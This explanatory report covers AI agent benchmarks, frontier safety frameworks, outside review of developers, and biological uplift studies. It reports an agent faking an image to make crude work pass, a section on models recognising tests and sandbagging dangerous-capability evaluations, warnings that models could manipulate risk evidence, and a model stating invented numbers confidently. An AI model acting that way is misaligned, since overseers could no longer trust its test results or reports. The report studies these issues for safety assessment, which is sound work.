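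Better models account for only part of this rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer agents also had better software, up to 24 hours per project and a larger budget, which was $30 per project in the original tests and $150 for Fable 5. The researchers found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so they added a second agent that inspects each result as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. This improved the results, and the compounding formula leaves out this kind of error correction. Under the new conditions but with a $50 budget, Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 8.3%.

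These rates are far below those on GDPval, where GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, it did so in only 6.3% of projects. Both tests measure whether the model's work is at least as good as a professional's, so a stricter standard probably explains little of the gap. The tasks, however, are very different. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which a model can produce by writing text or code. Many Remote Labor Index projects require 3D modelling, video or sound, and the agent has to operate graphical software and judge what it sees and hears.

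A project also fails if one important part of it does. An agent could draw a good floor plan and still fail because the rendering showed a different bathroom. When Scale Labs analysed failed projects from the first round, it found that 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, as when a house changed shape between two drawings. Some projects failed in more than one way.

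Task length does not seem to explain the low rate. Success on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a person had needed. Current models fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours. Each model had at most 38 successes, so the study could have missed a modest effect of length. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about applying METR's curve, which comes mostly from software tasks, to work in general.

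Whether a project passes also depends on how people check it. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. Someone who looked only at the picture might accept the work, though anyone who opened the model would see the difference. An automatic judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace its human evaluators passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that the humans passed.

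Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out much of a freelancer's job, because it excludes projects that involve dealing directly with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this benchmark and in GDPval are well defined and largely self-contained. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but they don't expect a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole digital profession.

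Epoch AI's test of models on its own work comes closer to a real job, although it covers only one organisation. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart it had to design in Epoch's style. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next generation did not meet the standard either.

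However, Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates this work. If a benchmark drops each task that models master, its score can stay low while models take over more and more of the job.

### Capability, reliability and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability, reliability and adoption are distinct. A model that books the right flight nine times out of ten is capable of booking flights, but few people would let it spend their money unsupervised. Even a reliable model changes little until organisations rearrange their work around it, which may require new procedures, staff training and agreement on who is liable for mistakes. On this view, benchmark scores can rise quickly while the economy changes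 slowly. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, reliability will improve, but the ratio between the horizons will stay the same. If Mythos Preview's extrapolated 95% horizon of half an hour doubled every four months, it would reach 16 hours in about 20 months, so reliability would lag capability by less than two years.

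The improvement also extends beyond programming. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged how well models performed on over 6,000 workplace tasks. Progress was mostly broad and continuous, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. This makes it less likely that the gains are confined to a few subjects, although the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could address.

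A study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang offers a test of both positions. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Gains in capability did not produce equal gains in output, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The difference does not have to come from unreliable code, however. Suppose that writing code makes up a share s of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Output then grows by a factor of

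1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

which equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. Flawless code would therefore produce the same result if programmers spent the other 64% of their time deciding what to build, reviewing changes and talking to users. The same figures could also arise if AI sped up more of the work but programmers lost part of the gain to fixing its mistakes.

A 30% rise in releases is evidence that some of the benefit already reaches finished products. Whether the gap is closing depends on how the ratio of releases to coding activity changes as models improve, and one pair of figures is not enough to measure that change. The download figures suggest a limit that better models may not remove, since people have only so much use for new software, even if all of it works.

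## How capability results become risk decisions

A firm can learn how far to trust a model by trying it on low-stakes work, but a developer can't use trial and error to find out whether its model would help someone build a weapon. It has to rely on tests, most of them run before release. Companies publish frontier safety frameworks to explain how they will use the results to make decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have followed.

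### From a route to harm to a decision

The frameworks differ in detail, but a full assessment generally goes through these steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a route to harm | Knowledge of past attacks and of why others failed | The stages an attacker must complete, and who might try |
| Set a capability threshold | Those stages | A statement of what a model would have to make possible |
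| Run cheap tests | Automatic questions and tasks about the stages | Scores to compare with levels fixed in advance |
| Elicit the best performance | The model with its refusals removed, good tools and ample computation | An estimate of what a determined attacker could get from it |
| Compare with experts | Qualified people's results on the same tasks | Evidence of whether the model has skills that attackers lack |
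| Run an uplift study | People working with and without the model | The difference in their success |
| Decide | All the results, and doubts about them | A finding that the model has crossed the threshold, has not, or might have |
| Apply safeguards | The finding and the route to harm | Restrictions, and an estimate of the remaining risk |

Tax fraud can illustrate the steps, though it is far less serious than the harms these frameworks cover. Suppose a developer worries that its model will help people claim tax refunds on goods that never existed. A fraudster has to register a company, forge invoices, file the claim, answer the tax office's questions and move the money. If most amateurs fail at answering the questions, the developer should test whether the model can help them do that. A test of forging invoices would reveal little about how much danger the model adds.

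The threshold has to specify whom the model would help and the baseline for measuring that help. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed baseline prevents a series of small increases from escaping notice. If five successive models each raised an amateur's chance of success by 3 percentage points, none would look dangerous compared with its predecessor, but together they would have added 15 points.

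Developers can run inexpensive automated tests on every model, but the scores mean little unless they have tried to get the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. OpenAI's framework calls for the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release a model's weights, it should also consider retraining the model for the task, since an attacker could do the same. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better method. In the public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several attempts, although it considered a serious underestimate unlikely.

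A comparison with experts can show that a model has knowledge an amateur lacks, but not that the amateur could use it. In the Oxford study, patients using a model did much worse than the model did alone, which is a reason to doubt that amateurs could. An uplift study tests this directly by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers give the model to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another.

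Such studies need many participants. In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 12 succeed with the model and 8 without it. The difference is 4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 12, so the developer can't rule out either zero uplift or a large one. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side of the estimate would take about 17 times as many people, which is hardly feasible for laboratory work that lasts weeks.

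At OpenAI, the test results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by experts or a laboratory study. Under the company's framework, the group reaches its finding by "holistic judgment" rather than by a formula, and it considers how far the tests can be trusted.

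### Ruling out and ruling in

An easy test can rule out a danger if the harm requires the ability being tested and the model fails. For example, a model that doesn't know when a company may claim a tax refund cannot coach an amateur fraudster through a call from the tax office. A model that passes may still be no help during the call, because the amateur might ask it the wrong question or the official might want to inspect the warehouse.

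A calculation with invented numbers shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 98% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 1%

If a model passes the test, the estimated chance that it is harmful rises only from 20% to about 29%. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass too. Once harmful and harmless models both pass 98% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate at 20%.

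When a model beats specialists on a virology test, its developer can no longer argue that the model knows too little to be dangerous, although the result does not show that the model could help anyone make a weapon. To argue again that the model lacks the knowledge, the developer needs a harder test that the model fails. Harder tests cost more and take longer, and the developer may eventually run out of tests that the model fails.

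In response to this problem, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance in October 2024 and instead required a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. By February 2026, it found that it could no longer easily make that case for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

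In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but for the first time it applied the safeguards for that capability as a precaution, because it could not rule the danger out. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) counts Google DeepMind as the third developer to add protections because its tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. The new protections included tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring.

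In August 2026 OpenAI applied this reasoning to the highest level of its framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

Precautionary classifications are easy to misread. A headline that a model has reached a "High" risk level may mean that the developer has shown the model can do something dangerous, or only that the developer can't rule it out. Precautions also hinder some legitimate work, since a filter that blocks dangerous questions will block some harmless ones from biologists. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm is at stake, which no capability test measures.

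### Attempts, added chance and harm

The added risk from a model is roughly

R = N × Δp × H

where N is the number of people who attempt a harmful act in a year, Δp the amount by which the model raises their chance of success, and H the harm from each success.

In an invented example, a model that is good at impersonating company accountants raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points in two crimes. The first is a small refund fraud, attempted 100,000 times a year, with a loss of $2,000 per success. The added harm is 100,000 × 0.02 × $2,000, or $4 million a year. The second is an attack on a national payment system, attempted five times a year, with $20 billion in damage per success. The added harm is 5 × 0.02 × $20 billion, or $2 billion a year, which is 500 times as much from the same capability. If all five attackers were experts who gained nothing from the model, the added harm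 from these attacks would be zero.

Even a good uplift study measures only Δp, the change in each attempt's chance of success. For rare and catastrophic attacks, nobody has reliable data on N, the number of attempts, so the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten even if the study is accurate. The model may also increase N by making the crime look feasible. If ten people a year try, each with a 1% chance of success, and the model leads 50 to try, each with a 3% chance, expected successes rise from 0.1 to 1.5 a year. A calculation that kept N at ten would put the increase at 0.2 instead of 1.4.

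OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also tracks only outcomes that people could not already cause with existing tools at the same scale and cost, and that society could not undo or stop in time. The company no longer assesses political persuasion under this framework because it judged that the risks did not meet these criteria. The criteria focus attention on the worst outcomes, but a smaller harm that is very common could do more damage in total and still fall outside the framework.

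Safeguards reduce the number of attackers who get the model's help. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers can get past models' safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. If the tries are independent, each has about a 7% chance of succeeding. These safeguards alone would only halve the risk from attackers who persist for ten tries. But if the developer also monitored use, and each failed try had a one-in-five chance of getting the attacker banned, about a quarter would get through. This is why developers combine several imperfect safeguards. The calculation does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor or ban their users.

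### Thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to compare. The table uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework:

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would make possible |
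|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the whole process without people |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Obtaining and using weapons with catastrophic potential |
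| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | Doing without one of the few hundred leading specialists |
| Google DeepMind, first uplift level | People with low to medium resources | Enough added success to raise expected harm on a severe scale |

To reach a novice threshold, a model needs to supply what ordinary specialists know, so a comparison with specialists is relevant, though not conclusive. Matching a typical specialist isn't enough for OpenAI's Critical level, because the person using the model is already a specialist. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether the model can replace someone whose skill is rare, and the average score of a panel of PhDs provides almost no evidence about that.

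OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches its High level, and security controls while the model is in development. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and under the April 2025 version of its framework it must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, which include filters for dangerous requests, checks on trusted users and rewards for people who find weaknesses. For novel weapons, it would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request and advise policymakers on the most likely threats. Before an external launch, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a documented argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

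The frameworks agree less on other dangers. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyber attacks if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. This definition does not mention novices or experts. Google DeepMind also has a cyber threshold, but Anthropic's table has no separate one.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI research if it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Models reach Anthropic's threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research done by AI doubles the pace of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. A model could therefore make researchers much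 more productive, and count as High at OpenAI, without coming near Anthropic's threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its most important commitment, the promise in earlier versions to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. The policy also no longer sets a fixed list of controls for each future level of capability, and instead describes what a developer would have to argue to show that its models are safe.

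Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold if the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models have shown that they can contain the risk. Both conditions require evidence about competitors that Anthropic concedes in the policy it often won't have. Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

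Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but says the effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. Both points can be true. A promise gives outsiders little protection if a company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep, but they at least learn this when the company withdraws it openly.

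OpenAI had already allowed itself similar flexibility. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

### Who judges the developers

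Developers write their own thresholds, run the tests and decide what the results mean. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, although a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy make the final decision. These people know the models best, but their company loses money if they delay a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it doesn't establish how certain OpenAI must be that a model is safe and contains little about the tests.

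Companies can also change their thresholds. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its AI research threshold would not apply if progress stayed constant, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Its reason was that AI might merely continue to offset the slowdown. It also admitted that the threshold had been hard to apply. The change may well be sensible, but Anthropic was revising a threshold meant to constrain its own conduct.

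One response is to have outsiders check the work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by their own actions. The three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Such a review can find weak reasoning, but not evidence that the company left out.

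METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but doubts the company's reading of its own early-warning threshold for automated research, which METR thinks the models had plausibly already crossed. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing five days after METR published the review that it had met the threshold, basing this judgement on the models it expected to build and not on those it had observed.

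Greater access brought more secrecy in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the information is also commercially valuable, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement as long as METR is free to displease the company.

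Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also demand a review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, reports that evaluators with access similar to employees' have since begun work at the company. He also proposes laws that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing.

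The European Union already has such a law for the most capable general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, a model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it define unacceptable levels of risk in advance, report their assessments to the EU's AI Office and normally bring in independent evaluators. Developers still do most of the testing, but the Commission can ask for more and fine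 those that refuse.

### When a model recognises a test

Models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. A model might avoid a harmful act that it would commit in ordinary use, or it might score below its true level on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. Outside evaluators have the same problem, since models may recognise their tests just as easily as the developer's.

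Sandbagging undermines the most useful kind of evidence, a failure on an easy test. In the earlier example, a failure reduced the chance that the model was dangerous from 20% to about 1%, because a dangerous model almost never failed. Suppose instead that a dangerous model deliberately fails half the tests it could pass. It then fails 51% of the time, and the chance that a model that fails is dangerous becomes

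(0.2 × 0.51) / (0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 24%

This is slightly higher than before the test, so the failure no longer offers any reassurance.

OpenAI requires its evaluators either to elicit the model's full ability or to assume a cautious upper limit for it. Training the model on correct answers can sometimes reveal an ability it was hiding. Evaluators can also check its chain of thought for signs that it suspects it is being tested, although this isn't conclusive. Records of ordinary use help because a model is less likely to mistake ordinary use for a test. They come too late for the release decision, though a developer can collect some from its own staff beforehand.

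Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they could manipulate that evidence as well as their own test results. It therefore recommends that developers treat much of that evidence as suspect. The August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

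## Biological and chemical misuse

The First Key Update reports that language models troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94% of specialists, a finding that comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Developers use the test to help judge whether a model could assist someone in making a biological weapon. The test measures only a model's knowledge, but the danger also depends on what people can do in a laboratory with the model's help.

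### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created the VCT. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer language model, virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. The questions cover laboratory methods and why experiments fail, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions, 172 require interpreting an image.

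Questions about failed experiments are meant to test tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and rarely write down. A bread recipe gives the baking time, but it takes experience to tell whether a loaf is dense because the yeast was dead or the dough was too cold. Laboratory manuals similarly describe how an experiment should go and cover few of the ways it can go wrong. A beginner would normally need an experienced colleague to help diagnose a failure, and a model might take the colleague's place. But tacit knowledge also includes manual and visual skills that no written question can test.

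The experts averaged 22.1%. In its June 2026 system card (release report) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports scores of 56% for that model, 57% for Mythos Preview, 50% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 47% for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic used all 279 questions, the standard error of each score is about three points. The one-point difference between the two Mythos models is therefore within sampling error, but their lead over the experts is too large to be due to chance.

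The experts' score is below the 25% that guessing would earn on a test with four options and one right answer. The scoring is presumably stricter, for example by requiring people to pick out every correct statement. Images are not the main reason for the low score, because experts averaged 21.1% on the questions without them. The score doesn't show that virologists misjudge four out of five problems in their own laboratories, where they can look at the equipment and repeat a step.

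Anthropic treats a score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as notable if it reaches the experts' average. All four models scored more than twice that average, so the test can no longer rule out danger from any of them.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether models help beginners do the physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use language models, they randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They chose these models partly for their VCT scores, and the models ran without the filters that normally block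 dangerous requests.

The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together imitate the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Although the models had scored highly on written virology questions, access to them did not visibly improve the completion rate.

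Few people in either group finished, but the models apparently had a smaller benefit, helping people get started and progress further. Among those with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner. The group with models had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked across the tasks.

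So few successes make the main comparison very imprecise. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an effect that a biosecurity expert would consider important.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people complete a task using the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with a language model, but the data are compatible with any figure from 15% to 52%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

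An effect much larger than 2.6-fold on a typical task therefore looks unlikely for these models and users, but a doubling, no effect, or a slight negative effect is still possible. The estimate is also weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been with more successes, because the researchers had not planned it and added it in response to the low completion rates.

The participants' records suggest that errors were one reason the models did not help more. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA assembly task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these errors, but a beginner has little basis for doubting a confident answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because videos show the hand movements involved.

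Poor use of the models may be another reason. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, although people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The patients in the Oxford study had similar trouble getting information from a model that could provide it.

The measured benefit of language models is larger in computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Accuracy on a computer and success at a laboratory bench are different measures, so comparing 4.16 with 1.42 doesn't show exactly how much of the benefit is lost at the bench. But one would expect some loss if carrying out a plan is harder than writing it.

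Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because the models date from mid-2025, participants could not study outside the sessions, and future users may be better at getting help from a model. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and divided the project into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine.

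Anthropic's trials with Mythos 5, a 2026 model, assessed written plans. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. According to Anthropic, those with the model did significantly better, but three people are a very small comparison group. A convincing plan may also fail in the lab, as most of the Boston participants' efforts did.

### Is knowledge what attackers lack?

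The Boston trial supports a common argument against alarm over high test scores, that lack of knowledge is not attackers' main obstacle. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs practical skill, materials that suppliers may refuse to sell, and a group that can keep working in secret after repeated failures. A language model can describe these but not supply them. Anthropic's trial of attack planning fits this argument. Five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to develop plans and reported that it helped least with acquisition and production. Reviewers who tested the plans found at least one critical gap in each.

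The usual reply is that some people already have the skills, materials and organisation, and that a model helps them most. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that an attack succeeds only if the attackers have enough knowledge, enough hands-on skill, and the necessary materials and organisation, and that these are independent:

| | Knowledge without model | Knowledge with model | Hands-on skill | Materials and organisation | Success without model | Success with model |
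|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 50% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Well-funded team | 50% | 75% | 60% | 70% | 21% | 31.5% |

The model multiplies the novice's chance by five and the team's by only 1.5, but it adds 0.2 percentage points to the novice's chance and 10.5 to the team's, about 50 times as much. A study that reports only ratios would make the novice seem the greater concern. The total risk also depends on how many people try. If there were more than about 50 such novices per team, the novices would account for more of the added risk.

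There is some evidence that trained users gain more from AI models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. When chemists tested Mythos 5, Anthropic also found that the model gave more help to users who knew more. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic considers the help "limited" for people who could not otherwise make biological or chemical weapons, but is less certain about people who already have expertise.

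Neither argument justifies ignoring the other group. If hands-on skill is the novice's main obstacle, better written answers will help only a little, but models that interpret photographs of an experiment or guide someone through it in real time might help more. The trial's participants had access to some of these features but often didn't use them. Models can also do more when software lets them plan and use laboratory tools, so a trial of chat assistants may not predict what such systems can do.

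### CB-1 and known weapons

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons roughly correspond to these two kinds of attacker. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background with known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise need for new weapons.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but says it is hard to be fully confident. Its experts found that the model gave specific, usable information that could save even specialists substantial time. The VCT score supports this, as do two long written virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.77 and 0.91 against a preset level of 0.80. The 0.77 was slightly below earlier models' scores, mainly because Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers that left out details the rubric rewarded. Anthropic did not take the decline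 as evidence of less ability.

As a precaution, Anthropic now treats even its small models as having reached CB-1. It did so for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, on the basis of automated tests alone (Anthropic, 2026). CB-1 therefore no longer distinguishes much between Anthropic's models, though it still determines which safeguards they get.

### Mythos 5 and the case for CB-2

The decision about CB-2 was much closer. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from a crop-defence exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have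 taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

If a generalist with a model can match a leading specialist, the model has replaced scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 describes. But only six teams took part, and if all six had been equally good, generalist teams would still have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. All the teams also used the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

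Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. Anthropic reports that the specialists scored slightly higher this time because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed, although the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Together, the two exercises suggest that the model closes much of the gap between generalists and specialists on this kind of task, but perhaps not all of it.

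Mythos 5 also did well on two automated tests that used unpublished biological data. In one, it had to predict and improve the properties of RNA sequences, and its predictions were better than those of 90% of the 57 human test-takers, who came from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. In the other, it predicted which modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly, and it did this better than any other model tested. Anthropic considers both abilities necessary for designing something new, but far from sufficient.

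The evidence against CB-2 concerns the model's judgement. Experts who tried to get the most dangerous help they could from Mythos 5 found that it recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced new ideas. It tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and it underestimated how failures add up over a long project. Sometimes it identified a flaw in the user's plan and carried out the plan anyway. The chemists found that it presented numbers with equal confidence whether it had looked them up or made them up.

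A team with a leading specialist could catch many of these errors, but the CB-2 threshold is about a team without one. Anthropic therefore concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

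### Significant help below the threshold

Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts developing a new biological weapon, and materially increase their chance of success. This is compatible with the finding on CB-2 because that threshold depends on whether the model can replace a rare specialist. In the invented example, the model raised the well-funded team's chance of success by half, from 21% to 31.5%. If a leading specialist would have raised it to 60%, the team would still have good reason to recruit one, so the model would be below CB-2.

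The wording of the threshold therefore matters. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party record of policy changes, reports that the earlier version referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Version 3.3 requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new wording is easier to test. But a model that greatly helps experts without replacing the best of them would meet the old threshold more easily than the new one.

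Despite the finding, Anthropic restricted access to the model's biological abilities by releasing the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has additional filters that restrict advanced biology research, and vetted users can apply for access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. Anthropic judged the remaining risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models. It also thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights.

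### Opus 5.5 and the experts behind the findings

Anthropic made the same two findings about Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. It treats the model as having reached CB-1 because it is broadly as capable as earlier models in that category. On CB-2, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 and still had that model's weaknesses. It struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the field overlooked. Anthropic gave it the same additional biology filters as Fable 5.

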